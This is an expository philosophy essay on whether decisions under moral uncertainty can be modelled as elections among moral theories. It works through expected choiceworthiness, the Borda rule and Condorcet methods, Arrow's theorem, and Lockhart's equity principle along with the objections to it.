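# Whether moral theories under uncertainty are like voters in an election

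## How moral theories came to be treated as voters

Moral uncertainty is not knowing which moral theory or claim is true, even when one knows the ordinary facts that bear on a choice. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Even if she knows exactly what the money would do in either case, she may not know whether she is free to spend it on the meal, because she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are. One proposal, borrowed from the theory of elections, is that Alice should let the moral theories she finds plausible vote on her options, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is to be true. But people usually defend voting rules as fair to the voters, and it is far from obvious that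 anyone can owe fairness to a moral theory. The proposal therefore needs a justification, and philosophers disagree about whether it has one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* traces the problem of how to act under moral uncertainty to a seventeenth-century dispute between Jansenist theologians and Jesuits. The Jansenists held that one must avoid any action with even a small probability of being wrong, while the Jesuits allowed an action if the principle permitting it was at least as probable as the principle forbidding it. Interest revived towards the end of the twentieth century, partly over abortion, and grew after Ted Lockhart published a book on the subject in 2000. Some philosophers, including Brian Weatherson and Elizabeth Harman, deny that there is a problem to solve. They think that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral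 principles and the facts as she sees them, and that her doubts about the principles make no difference. The voting proposal is for people who find this view hard to accept.

### Hedging between theories

Three terms recur in this literature. A *credence* is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, and a person's credences in rival theories sum to at most 1. *Choiceworthiness* is the strength of the reasons for choosing an option according to a given moral theory. *Appropriateness* is how suitable an option is in light of one's credences in all the theories together. MacAskill and colleagues define A as more appropriate than B if a rational and morally conscientious person with the same options and beliefs as the decision-maker would prefer A to B. An appropriate option can still be wrong according to the true theory.

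The simplest rule, known as My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever theory one believes most. One problem is that its advice depends on how one counts theories. Suppose Sophie has credence 0.6 in utilitarianism and 0.4 in a theory that forbids killing one person to save ten. The rule implies that she should kill the one. Then she learns that there are two slightly different versions of her utilitarianism, and she has credence 0.3 in each. Killing is still right under both versions, but the theory that forbids it is now her favourite, so the advice reverses. Another rule, My Favourite Option, avoids this problem by choosing the option most likely to be right, whichever theories support it, but it gives no weight to how wrong an option might be.

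*Normative Uncertainty* (MacAskill 2014) gives a case that shows why that matters. A doctor has one vial of a drug and three patients with the same condition, a man and two chimpanzees. The whole vial would cure either the man or both chimpanzees. Split among the three, it would leave the man very nearly cured (a value of 99 instead of 100) and each chimpanzee half cured (50 instead of 100). The doctor has credence 0.5 that chimpanzee welfare has no moral value and credence 0.5 that it matters as much as human welfare. Giving everything to the man is worth 100 on either view. Giving everything to the chimpanzees is worth 0 on the first view and 200 on the second, an average of 100. Splitting the vial is worth 99 or 199, an average of 149. (The thesis's table gives the man-only option 0 on the second view, where its description of the case implies 100, but splitting has the highest average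 either way.) Splitting looks like the sensible choice, yet neither of the two favourite rules would ever select it, because it is second best on both views and the doctor can therefore be certain that it is not the best option.

The rule that selects it is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*: multiply the choiceworthiness of an option on each theory by one's credence in that theory, and add up the results. In symbols, with C for credence and CW for choiceworthiness,

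E(A) = C(T₁) × CW₁(A) + C(T₂) × CW₂(A) + …

This is the standard method for decisions under factual uncertainty, with moral theories in place of states of the world. MacAskill and colleagues argue that moral uncertainty should be treated the same way. Moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise, but this is no reason to treat them differently. Mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either, and it is still reasonable to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that returns a dollar if the thousandth digit of π is a 7. They also imagine someone who is unsure whether chickens are persons, and who cannot tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. They think it would be bizarre if she had to find out which it was before she could decide what to eat for dinner.

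### Two obstacles to taking an average

Calculating expected choiceworthiness requires numbers that moral theories often don't provide. A *merely ordinal theory* ranks options but gives no meaning to how much better one is than another. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example. On that theory, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but it makes little sense to ask whether the first gap is larger than the second. Any numbers that preserve this order represent the theory equally well. Formally, if a function CW represents a merely ordinal theory, so does f(CW) for every strictly increasing f. An average of such numbers therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of spacing.

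Not every theory is in this position. For example, a version of utilitarianism on which people should maximise expected wellbeing might imply that saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a coin flip between saving two people and saving nobody. The step from nobody saved to one saved would then be the same size as the step from one to two, so differences in choiceworthiness would be meaningful. Any theory whose ranking of risky options obeys the axioms of expected utility theory yields an *interval scale*, on which only the unit and the zero point are arbitrary, so CW can be replaced only by k × CW + c, for any positive k.

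The other obstacle comes from the free choice of k. Averaging over two theories requires an *intertheoretic comparison*, which compares the size of a moral difference according to one theory with its size according to another. On a rights-based theory it is wrong to kill one person to save fifty, and on a utilitarian theory it is wrong not to. To average the two, one must know on which theory more is at stake. Multiplying all the utilitarian numbers by a thousand leaves the utilitarian theory unchanged but makes it dominate the average. Some pairs of theories have enough in common to fix the relative scale of their numbers, but this pair does not seem to.

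Several philosophers took these difficulties to show that moral theories cannot be weighed against each other. James Hudson concluded in 1989 that hedging between ethical theories is impossible, and Edward Gracely concluded in 1996 that one should follow the theory most likely to be right. MacAskill and colleagues report that John Broome called the problem of comparisons "devastating" in conversation, and that Derek Parfit called it "fatal". They think these critics assume that a single rule must cover every case, so that anyone who cannot maximise expected choiceworthiness everywhere must give up on weighing theories. They instead choose a rule according to how much information the theories provide. *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, a piece on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that if each theory gives only an ordering of the options, a rule can respond only to those orderings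 and to the credences in the theories.

### The mapping from social choice

A rule that turns orderings and weights into a decision looks like a voting rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the analogy "natural" and lists proposals along these lines by Ittay Nissan-Rozen in 2012, MacAskill in 2016 and Christian Tarsney in 2019. Most of the later argument concerns MacAskill's version, which appeared in the journal *Mind* and makes up most of the third chapter of the book by MacAskill and colleagues.

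The chapter draws on social choice theory, the study of how to combine the preferences or welfare of many individuals into one ranking for the group. In economist Amartya Sen's framework, each individual has a utility function, which represents their preferences as numbers, and a *social welfare functional* is a rule that turns a set of those functions into a single social one. Utilitarianism is one such rule, which adds up the utilities, and maximin is another, which ranks outcomes by how the worst-off person fares. The proposal applies this framework to moral theories.

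| Social choice | Moral uncertainty |
|---|---|
| Individuals | Moral theories |
| An individual's preferences or utility function | A theory's choiceworthiness ordering or function |
| A rule for social choice | A rule for acting under moral uncertainty |
| Utilitarianism | Maximising expected choiceworthiness |

MacAskill and colleagues give two grounds for treating moral theories as voters. The first is that social choice and decision-making under moral uncertainty have a very similar formal structure, including the obstacles. Economists have long asked whether preferences have strengths as well as an order, and whether anyone can compare one person's gain with another's. The same questions arise for moral theories, as the problems of merely ordinal theories and of intertheoretic comparisons. Voting theory is roughly the part of social choice theory in which the answer to both questions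 is no, and it has many rules and theorems ready for use. The second ground, which they describe as more intuitive, is that both tasks involve finding the "best compromise", whether among people with competing preferences or among possible theories with competing recommendations.

Theorems about weighted orderings apply to moral theories as well as to voters, because the two are formally alike. The reasons for adopting a voting rule do not carry over in the same way. An economist who adds up utilities and a doctor who averages over moral theories, weighted by her credences, may perform the same calculation. But the economist is balancing different people's interests, while the doctor is trying to act well when at most one of her theories is true. This difference does little harm in the bottom row of the table, because expected choiceworthiness has already been defended independently of the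 analogy, as an extension of the ordinary theory of risk. When theories are merely ordinal, that defence is unavailable, and the case for a rule depends more on the analogy.

### The case of the judge

The main example in MacAskill and colleagues concerns Julia, a judge who is very confident that the defendant, Smith, is innocent of murder. A crowd outside wants a conviction. If she acquits him, the crowd will riot and several people will die. She can declare him guilty (option A), call for a retrial (B), or declare him innocent (C). A retrial would clear him later, when a riot is much less likely. Julia divides her credence among three merely ordinal theories, which rank the options but don't measure how much better one is than another. She has credence 0.35 in a form of utilitarianism that ranks A over B over C, 0.34 in a form of common-sense morality that ranks B over C over A, and 0.31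 in a deontological (duty-based) theory that ranks C over B over A.

Both favourite rules select A, since the utilitarian theory has the highest credence and A is the option most likely to be best. So Julia would convict a man she believes innocent because of a one-percentage-point lead, even though she has credence 0.65 that convicting him is the worst option. The retrial is almost as likely to be best, and she can be certain that it is at least second best. The authors think this certainty should outweigh the small difference in probability, and that a rule which uses only the top of each ranking ignores important information.

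The voting rule they prefer is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. For each theory, an option's *Borda score* is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. Its *credence-weighted Borda score* is the sum of its Borda scores across the theories, each multiplied by the credence in that theory. Under the *Borda rule*, one option is more appropriate than another exactly when its credence-weighted Borda score is higher.

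| Theory | Credence | A (guilty) | B (retrial) | C (innocent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.35 | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Common-sense | 0.34 | −2 | +2 | 0 |
| Deontological | 0.31 | −2 | 0 | +2 |
| **Weighted score** | | **−0.60** | **0.68** | **−0.08** |

The retrial wins comfortably, and conviction comes last.

*Pairwise majority comparison* also selects the retrial. It compares the options two at a time, and the winner of each pair is the one Julia thinks more likely to be the more choiceworthy. The retrial beats conviction by 0.65 to 0.35 and acquittal by 0.69 to 0.31. An option that beats every rival in pairwise comparison is a *Condorcet winner*, named after the Marquis de Condorcet, Borda's contemporary. A rule that always selects such an option when there is one is a *Condorcet extension*. An option's weighted Borda score is the sum of its margins in the pairwise contests. The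 retrial's margins are 0.30 and 0.38, so its score is 0.68.

Condorcet extensions and the Borda rule can pick different winners, though. MacAskill and colleagues compare two players in a tennis tournament. One beats everyone, each time by a tie-break in the final set. The other loses to her by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. A Condorcet extension makes the first player the champion, while the Borda rule picks the second. MacAskill and colleagues admit that it is not obvious which is the better model for moral uncertainty. Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In their second example, a manager must choose among three job applicants, with credence 0.3 in a theory that ranks A over B over C, 0.3 in one that ranks B over C over A, and 0.4 in one that ranks C over A over B. A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. The three rankings are rotations of one another, so it seems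 right that the one with the most credence should prevail. The Borda rule does select C, with a score of 0.2 against 0 for A and −0.2 for B.

The analogy alone does not settle which voting rule to use. In his thesis, MacAskill (2010) argued that, in one of the informational situations he considered, every satisfactory procedure is a Condorcet extension. He later favoured the Borda rule, mainly because of how other rules respond when a person's credence in one theory rises.

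Julia's case is good evidence against My Favourite Option. It is weaker evidence for treating her theories as voters, because the reason for preferring the retrial is that it protects her against doing something ranked very low, and that reason doesn't depend on votes. Suppose Julia tried to calculate expected values anyway, and assigned 2, 1 and 0 to the first, second and third options on each theory. The retrial would win with 1.34, against 0.96 for acquittal and 0.70 for conviction. If she assigned 10, 1 and 0 on the utilitarian theory and left the other two unchanged, conviction would win with 3.5. Both sets of numbers fit the rankings. The Borda rule is in effect an average using the first set, in which each theory's options are equally spaced. Nothing in a merely ordinal theory supports equal spacing over unequal spacing, so the case for it has to come from somewhere else.

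### Two differences that the authors concede

MacAskill and colleagues name two places where the analogy with voters fails. In most elections each person has one vote, but Julia does not believe her three theories equally. MacAskill and colleagues say the obvious answer is to weight each theory by her credence in it, which makes the closer comparison weighted voting, as in a body where larger states cast more votes. The arithmetic works, but a large state has more votes because more people live in it, whereas a theory has more weight because it is more likely to be true. A defence of weighted voting that appeals to the people behind each vote therefore does not apply to theories.

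The other difference, which they consider more important, is that a morally uncertain person gets different kinds of information from different theories. Some of the theories she takes seriously may have interval scales and be comparable with each other, some may have interval scales but no common unit, and some may offer only a ranking. Social choice theorists generally assume that the same kind of information is available about everyone. They therefore propose a general procedure in which the method of combining theories depends on the information each provides. Expected choiceworthiness remains the default where comparisons exist. For theories with interval scales but no comparisons, they propose variance voting, which they defend on the ground that it gives each theory "equal say". For merely ordinal theories they use the Borda rule, and they suggest that its ability to handle mixed cases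 in a single step may be a further point in its favour.

They also note in passing that moral theories cannot vote strategically, which removes one common reason for choosing among electoral rules and raises the question of whether the other reasons apply to theories. In *Metanormative Methods*, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that has built a software tool for simulating a "moral parliament", distinguishes two ways in which a political analogy can be apt. It is functionally apt if it yields intuitively correct verdicts for the right reasons, and representationally apt if it captures something important about the normative structure of the decision. Julia's retrial supports the analogy functionally, at least as far as the verdict goes. To support it representationally, MacAskill and colleagues offer the similarity in form and the phrase "best compromise". They leave open why a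 rule that suits voters, who have interests and can object to how a decision was made, should also suit theories, which have no interests and cannot object.

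## What justifies voting among people, and why the reasons may not reach theories

Theorems about voting show which rules satisfy which conditions, but not why anyone should want those conditions satisfied. Adler (2016) points out in *Aggregating Moral Preferences* that the need to combine preferences comes from a view about what is good, how institutions should work, or what makes moral claims true, and never from social choice theory itself. Whether a voting rule suits moral theories therefore depends on what people use it for.

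### What combining rankings is for

Combining people's rankings can serve at least three purposes: promoting their interests, treating them fairly as participants in a decision, and helping to find a correct answer.

Adler uses the term *interest aggregation* for combining people's preferences in order to promote their interests, and he traces it to two assumptions. The first is that one outcome is morally better than another if it is better for some people and worse for nobody. The second is that what is better for a person is what she would prefer if she were rational, well informed and thinking only of herself. Preferences matter on this approach because satisfying them benefits people. An official who somehow knew everyone's preferences could therefore do the calculation without a ballot.

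A vote is different because an institution hands the decision to the people who vote. In *Social Choice or Collective Decision-making*, Mulligan separates two standards for judging the result. Suppose a group of friends want to have dinner together and each prefers a different restaurant. None of them is mistaken, and a good method of choosing treats each of them fairly. Now suppose three doctors disagree about which of two treatments will save a patient, and they know that exactly one will work. They all want the same thing, and a good method is likely to pick the right treatment. A *procedural justification* defends a voting rule by how it treats the voters, and an *epistemic justification* defends it by how likely it is to pick the correct answer.

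Accuracy and fairness can conflict. In Mulligan's example, two of three doctors are residents who are right 70% of the time, and the third is a specialist who is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, following the specialist alone gives an 85% chance of saving the patient, while a simple majority vote gives 84.7%. The residents should therefore have no say. Mulligan thinks it would be irrational and immoral of them to complain, since they want the patient to live and any concession to them would lower the patient's chance of survival. Among friends at a restaurant, however, a rule that always followed one of them would be plainly unfair.

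Mulligan argues that most political disputes resemble the doctors' disagreement more than the friends'. People who disagree about abortion, for example, think that there is a right answer and that their opponents are wrong. Even a dispute over whether a city should spend $10 million on its libraries or on a ballet company has a correct answer once an alderman proposes to choose whichever would make the city happier. The shared standard can be as minimal as a wish to do what is just. If Mulligan is right, accuracy is the natural standard for a vote on a moral question, at least when the voters are people.

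Adler's own subject is a rarer case, *ideal-advisor* theories, which hold that moral facts consist in what a group of rational, well-informed and impartial advisors would prefer. If the advisors would disagree, the theory needs a rule for turning their rankings into moral facts. Using such a rule seems closer to a vote among moral theories than any election is, since the inputs are moral rankings. But the advisors' preferences are supposed to make one thing morally better than another, so the advisors cannot all be wrong together. Julia's three theories are rival claims about which verdict is right, and her credence in a theory does nothing to make it true.

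### Arrow's theorem and the reasons behind it

In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a proof that a few attractive conditions on voting rules cannot all hold at once. The table defines his conditions and anonymity, a condition Kenneth May used in a 1952 theorem about majority rule.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible combination of individual rankings |
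| Pareto | If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of x against y depends only on how each individual ranks x against y |
| Non-dictatorship | There is no individual whose preferences always become the group's, whatever the others prefer |
| Anonymity | The result stays the same if voters swap rankings with one another |

Arrow's theorem applies when there are at least three options and at least two voters. If a rule always produces a complete and consistent ranking of the options and satisfies unrestricted domain, Pareto and independence, then one voter is a dictator.

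Familiar voting rules avoid dictatorship by failing another condition. Pairwise majority voting can produce a cycle, as it did for the manager with three job applicants. The Borda rule always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. Suppose three friends rank Thai food over Italian over Indian, and two rank Italian over Indian over Thai. Italian wins with a Borda score of 4, against 2 for Thai. If the two friends then move Indian to the bottom of their lists, Thai wins by 6 to 4, although nobody has changed how they rank Thai against Italian.

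Among people, the conditions have different kinds of support, and Pareto has the widest. If an option is better for everyone, choosing it promotes their interests. An institution that asks its members to decide and then overrules all of them has hardly let them decide. When a group is trying to find the truth, unanimity is often good evidence but not conclusive. Adler notes that on some views of morality, a whole community could be wrong about what is good, just as everyone could be wrong about the laws of physics.

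Anonymity and non-dictatorship rest mainly on fairness. *Each Counts for One* (Muñoz 2024) connects anonymity with equality among voters, which a rule violates if it gives some people two votes or lets one person decide everything. Concern for people's interests also supports both conditions, if everyone's welfare counts equally. Accuracy does not support them. Adler says that anonymity would be "unwarranted" if the rankings were only evidence of moral facts, because some members might have special expertise, and Mulligan's specialist is a dictator in Arrow's sense. Non-dictatorship is also a weak condition. Mulligan observes that a rule could satisfy it while ignoring all but two of 300 million voters.

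Unrestricted domain suits an institution that must reach a decision whatever its members want, and that should not exclude anyone for their preferences. It also suits interest aggregation if people's interests can conflict in any pattern. It is less compelling where some rankings could not arise. Adler finds it hard to believe that any ideal advisor would prefer an outcome with 100,000 tortured babies to an otherwise identical one with none, so a rule for combining advisors' rankings may not need to cover that preference.

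Independence is the most controversial of Arrow's conditions, according to Adler. One practical point in its favour is that, under the Borda rule, two friends who prefer Thai food to Indian could get their Italian meal by pretending otherwise, which is unfair to the friends who vote honestly. It is harder to see why promoting interests or finding the truth would require independence, because a person's view of a third option may reveal how strongly she prefers one of the other two, or how good her judgement is.

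How much the theorem matters therefore depends on the purpose of the vote, since the doctors can accept a dictator but the friends cannot. The theorem also does not apply to a choice between two options, or to rules that may leave some options unranked. Adler discusses a 1984 result by John Weymark about such incomplete rules. With anonymity and a slightly stronger version of Pareto in place, only one rule remains: x is at least as good as y if and only if everyone ranks x at least as high as y. This rule would not help Julia, because her theories do not agree about any pair of her options.

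### The objection

Voting among people may be justified by their interests, fairness and accuracy. One objection to treating moral theories as voters is that none of these reasons applies to theories. The argument for this objection can be reconstructed from the work of writers who had different aims.

1. A voting rule has authority over a decision only because following it promotes the voters' interests, treats them fairly or makes a correct decision more likely.
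2. Moral theories have no interests.
3. Moral theories have no claim to fair treatment.
4. The rankings that moral theories give are not the kind of evidence that voting improves.
5. So the comparison with voters gives no reason to follow a voting rule under moral uncertainty.

Julia may still be right to call for a retrial, and the Borda rule may still be a good rule, but the reasons would have to come from something other than the comparison between theories and voters. Hedden goes further in *Does MITE Make Right?* and, like Weatherson and Harman, doubts that moral uncertainty makes any important difference to what people ought to do. If it makes none, people don't need a voting rule for moral theories.

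**Interests.** Hedden makes a point about measurement that lends some support to the premise that theories have no interests. If two people undergo the same painful operation, protest equally loudly and show similar brain activity, we can reasonably assume that they suffer about equally. Hedden says it is not obvious what could support a similar comparison between two moral theories. Presumably this is because utilitarianism, unlike a person, is not affected when a decision goes against it, as when Julia acquits Smith.

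*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) appears to deny this premise. It recommends choosing what a parliament would choose if its delegates represented "the interests of each moral theory", in numbers proportional to one's credence in that theory. But "interests" may only be shorthand for whatever the theory ranks highly. On that reading, the model still gives definite answers, but it doesn't explain why the decision-maker should care how well each delegate does.

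A defender could say instead that the theories stand in for the people a decision affects, such as the eight children Alice's bed nets would protect. But those people have the same interests whichever theory is true, so Alice's credences would be the wrong weights for votes cast on their behalf.

**Fairness.** Giving one citizen two votes wrongs the other citizens, but a theory cannot be wronged by having little influence. It may therefore seem obvious that theories have no claim to fair treatment, and Andrew Sepielli has pressed an objection of this kind. Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty nevertheless often write as if theories could be treated fairly or unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues appeal to "equal say", the principle that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence. Lockhart proposed a Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, which holds that every theory has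 the same amount at stake in any given choice.

Hedden rejects Lockhart's principle. He compares totalism, which ranks outcomes by the total amount of happiness, with averagism, which ranks them by the average. Suppose someone could create ten billion people on another planet, each less happy than the average person on Earth by about the difference a hangnail makes. This choice might seem to matter far more under totalism than under averagism. Hedden doubts that anyone can make such comparisons, but he sees no reason to rule the difference out in advance, as Lockhart's principle does.

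A similar principle would be easier to defend among citizens. Giving one vote each to a passionate voter and a nearly indifferent one misrepresents how much they care, but it treats them as equals. If there is nobody to treat as an equal, equal votes lack this justification and still misrepresent. A defender of equal say could deny this third premise, or could reinterpret the principle as a ban on bias in the decision-maker. The reinterpretation does not require theories to have claims, so the defender would need another explanation of why the bias is wrong.

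Even if theories had a claim to fair treatment, that claim would not justify the Borda rule in particular. Muñoz points out that majority rule and a rule requiring unanimity both treat voters as equals. If Al wants to go to the Alps, and Bob and Cait want to go to the beach, majority rule sends them to the beach. Under a unanimity rule, each person has a veto, so neither destination wins. Both rules satisfy anonymity. Credence-weighted voting violates the ordinary form of anonymity, because swapping the rankings of two theories with different credences can change the result.

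Appealing to fairness to justify a voting rule may also be circular. Mulligan, discussing disputes between incommensurable values, notes that fair aggregation may be just one more moral good alongside those in dispute. Under a strict utilitarian theory, fairness has no weight of its own. So someone who adopts a voting rule because it is fair has already taken a side on a question she may be uncertain about.

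Accuracy looks like the most promising purpose for a vote among Julia's theories, because she wants to do what is right, as the doctors want to save their patient. *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory* (Mackie 2009) describes a precedent in political theory, where "epistemic democrats" defend voting as a procedure that approximates an independent standard of justice. Accuracy can also justify unequal weights, since the opinions of more reliable voters should count for more.

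Voting improves accuracy by pooling separate, fallible judgements. In Mulligan's model, each voter has a *competence*, the probability that his ranking is correct, and the basic result assumes that the voters' judgements are statistically independent. Suppose two treatments were equally likely to work beforehand, and two residents, each right 70% of the time, independently recommend the same one. Their agreement is new information, and the chance that they are right is about 84%. Condorcet's jury theorem extends the idea to large groups.

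Nothing comparable happens when Julia counts her theories' votes, because theories do not examine a case and form judgments about it as people do. Utilitarianism's ranking is correct in every case if the theory is true, and otherwise only when it happens to match the true ranking. Rival theories also cannot err independently, since at most one of them is true. Julia's credences already reflect her evidence, so applying the Borda rule gives her no reason to change her probability of 0.34 that a retrial is the best option.

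To deny the premise about evidence, a defender of voting among theories would have to identify a fallible source of the rankings, perhaps the philosophers who developed the theories or the intuitions that support them. Mulligan gives a case in which this reply works for people. Sally has thought about abortion as carefully as anyone could, and the government offers her the power to set the law by decree. Mulligan argues that she should decline if a public vote is more likely to reach the truth than she is, even if she expects the vote to go against her. The other voters have made their own judgements, and she can learn from them. The defender has to show that the theories' rankings contain similar information that is missing from the credences.

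The remaining reply is that there are reasons to follow a voting rule besides interests, fairness and accuracy. Compromise is an obvious candidate, and is one of the two grounds that MacAskill and colleagues give for comparing theories to voters. Among people, though, a compromise is usually valuable because it spares each side a heavy loss, is fair, or keeps the peace. Someone who recommends compromise between theories has to say which of these benefits it brings, or name another.

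MacAskill and colleagues also adapt a condition from voting theory. The *twin condition* requires that if someone joins an electorate and votes exactly as an existing member does, the outcome does not get worse in the newcomer's view. Their counterpart for moral uncertainty is *updating consistency*. Suppose that A is more appropriate than B, and that a certain theory also ranks A above B. If the decision-maker's credence in that theory rises and her other credences fall in proportion, A should remain more appropriate than B. They think it would be perverse if an option became less appropriate because the decision-maker grew more confident in a theory that favours it. Every Condorcet extension violates updating consistency, so they reject all such rules.

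This argument is about how a person's decisions should respond to her credences, and it doesn't depend on theories having interests or claims. If it succeeds, the first premise is false as a general claim about where a rule's authority can come from. But it still doesn't justify comparing theories to voters. Voting theory suggested the condition and supplied the rules to test, but the reason for accepting the condition has nothing to do with voters. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney holds that the principles for comparing and combining moral theories should instead be grounded in the content of the theories themselves, including the metaethical claims behind their verdicts.

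Hedden's discussion of another borrowed theorem suggests a limit to what formal conditions can do alone. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if individual and social preferences all obey the axioms of decision theory, then, with some further assumptions, one can represent social utility as a weighted sum of individual utilities. Stefan Riedener proved a counterpart for moral theories. Hedden objects that such a result helps only someone who already knows the overall ranking, and he has few intuitions about what morally uncertain people ought to do. This objection applies less to conditions on voting rules, because they can rule out methods without a ranking to start from. But each condition needs its own reason, and the usual reason for anonymity and non-dictatorship is that voters are people.

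## Whether a moral theory can be treated unfairly

Lockhart's Principle of Equity among Moral Theories, from his 2000 book, applies the idea of an equal vote to theories almost literally. Under the principle, a decision-maker assigns the same maximum rightness to the best available option on each theory she finds plausible, and the same minimum to the worst. If a theory ranks all the options equally, she treats them all as maximally right on that theory. She then maximises expected choiceworthiness using the rescaled numbers.

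MacAskill and colleagues compare this to range voting, in which each voter scores every candidate on a fixed scale, such as 0 to 10, and the candidate with the highest total wins. In their example, two theories each have credence 0.5 and an interval scale, but the scales have no common unit.

| Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2, original numbers | Theory 2, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
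| B | 9 | 90 | 9 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 10 |

Averaging the original numbers selects C, with 50 against 49.5 for B and 5 for A. But Theory 2 has larger numbers only because someone happened to choose a small unit for it. After rescaling, B wins with 9, against 5 for each of the others. The Borda rule gives all three options a score of 0 because, unlike Lockhart's principle, it ignores that B is nearly the best option on both theories.

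Lockhart expected critics to say that he had invented the principle just to make moral hedging possible. He replied that it might be seen as a principle of "fair competition among moral theories". Democracies count the votes of all qualified voters equally, however strongly each voter feels, and he thought his principle likewise gave no type of theory an unfair advantage.

### The objections from Sepielli and Sen

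Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, replies that nobody can treat a moral theory fairly or unfairly. MacAskill and colleagues agree. They allow that "unfair to Kantianism" might mean having too little credence in it. But that would be a mistake about the evidence for Kantianism, which equal votes would not correct.

Sepielli's other main objection, in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories* (2013), is that Lockhart's principle is arbitrary, even if one ought to equalise theories in some way. The principle equalises the best and worst options, but one could instead equalise, say, the best option and the average one. Other methods also treat theories equally, and some of them allow a choice to matter more on one theory than on another.

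Sen had made a similar complaint about people. Under the "zero-one rule", each person's worst alternative gets a utility of 0 and their best gets 1. Sen doubted the argument that this is fair between people, because other rules are just as symmetrical. Another rule, for example, assigns 0 to each person's worst alternative and makes the utilities of all their alternatives add up to 1. This matters here because people, unlike theories, can be treated unfairly. If fairness doesn't settle how to scale people's utilities, it wouldn't settle how to scale theories either, even if theories were owed fairness.

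Sepielli also objects that Lockhart imposes comparisons on theories from outside. A person's reasons for action would then depend partly on which rescaling method she had picked, which seems irrelevant to what she ought to do. Tarsney explains in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* that Lockhart's principle can compare the same two theories differently in different choices, and so can require someone to do what is worse according to every theory she finds plausible.

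Suppose someone has credence 0.5 in each of two moral theories and faces two separate choices. On each theory, the total value of her two actions is the sum of their individual values.

| Choice | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | 1 | 6 |
| First | B | 0 | 8 |
| First | C | 0 | 0 |
| Second | D | 6 | 1 |
| Second | E | 8 | 0 |
| Second | F | 0 | 0 |

In the first choice, rescaling both theories to run from 0 to 1 gives A an average of 0.875 and B 0.5, so she picks A. The second choice is the same with the theories reversed, so she picks D. Together A and D are worth 7 on each theory, while B and E would have been worth 8.

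### Equal say as neutrality

MacAskill and colleagues believe that some pairs of theories have no common scale, and they defend equal say as a way of making decisions in those cases. They don't defend Lockhart's principle as an account of how theories really compare. They think that if a theory implies that little is at stake in a choice, one should represent it that way.

One apparent example is utilitarianism and *prioritarianism*, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off. Suppose the utilitarian measures the value of a life by its length in years, and the prioritarian by the square root of that length. The seemingly natural assumption that saving a life matters equally on both theories then does not yield a consistent scale. Giving nine more years to someone who has lived 16 is worth 9 on the utilitarian scale and 1 on the prioritarian scale (√25 − √16), so one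 prioritarian unit would equal nine utilitarian units. Giving nine more years to someone who has lived 64 is worth 9 and about 0.54 (√73 − √64), so one prioritarian unit would equal about 16.5 utilitarian units (MacAskill and colleagues round this to 18).

If it isn't true that more is at stake on one theory than on the other, a decision-maker can't use the stakes to justify giving one of them more influence. MacAskill and colleagues say she should remain neutral about which theory is correct and not bias her decisions towards either. They conclude that, over a wide range of decisions, a theory's influence should depend only on her credence in it.

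Average and total utilitarianism illustrate the danger of bias, if we assume that they have no common unit. To combine them, someone could pick a population size at which a benefit to one person counts equally on both theories. If she picks a population of one, total utilitarianism will govern almost every real decision about population, whereas if she picks 10¹⁰⁰, average utilitarianism will.

MacAskill and colleagues quote a case from Hedden that shows how large the effect is. A policy would increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. If average happiness falls from 10 to 5, total happiness rises from 60 billion to 120 billion. On the one-person scale, the policy gains 60 billion according to total utilitarianism and loses 5 according to average utilitarianism. It therefore has the higher expected choiceworthiness unless one is more than 99.9999999916%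 confident in average utilitarianism. On the scale set at 10¹⁰⁰ people, the loss is 5 × 10¹⁰⁰ and the gain is still 60 billion. With equal credence in the two theories, the policy is neutral on a scale set at 12 billion people. Whether the policy comes out better or worse therefore depends on the scale, which neither theory specifies.

MacAskill and colleagues think that Lockhart's method also fails to give theories equal say. Suppose Sophie has credence 0.01 in an absolutist theory that forbids lying, and 0.99 in a form of utilitarianism on which value is capped at that of saving 10 billion lives and disvalue at that of forcing 10 billion people to live in agony. She can save her family from a murderer at the door by lying. If she treats the best conceivable options as equally good on both theories, and the worst as equally bad, a lie on the absolutist theory is as bad as 10 billion lives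 of agony on the utilitarian one. Suppose for simplicity that the utilitarian scale is 20 billion lives long and that her family has four members. Saving them then has an expected value of 0.99 × 4/20 billion, or about 0.0000000002 of the scale, while lying has an expected disvalue of 0.01 of the scale. MacAskill and colleagues find this incredible, and note that Sophie could not lie even if her credence in absolutism were 0.000001%.

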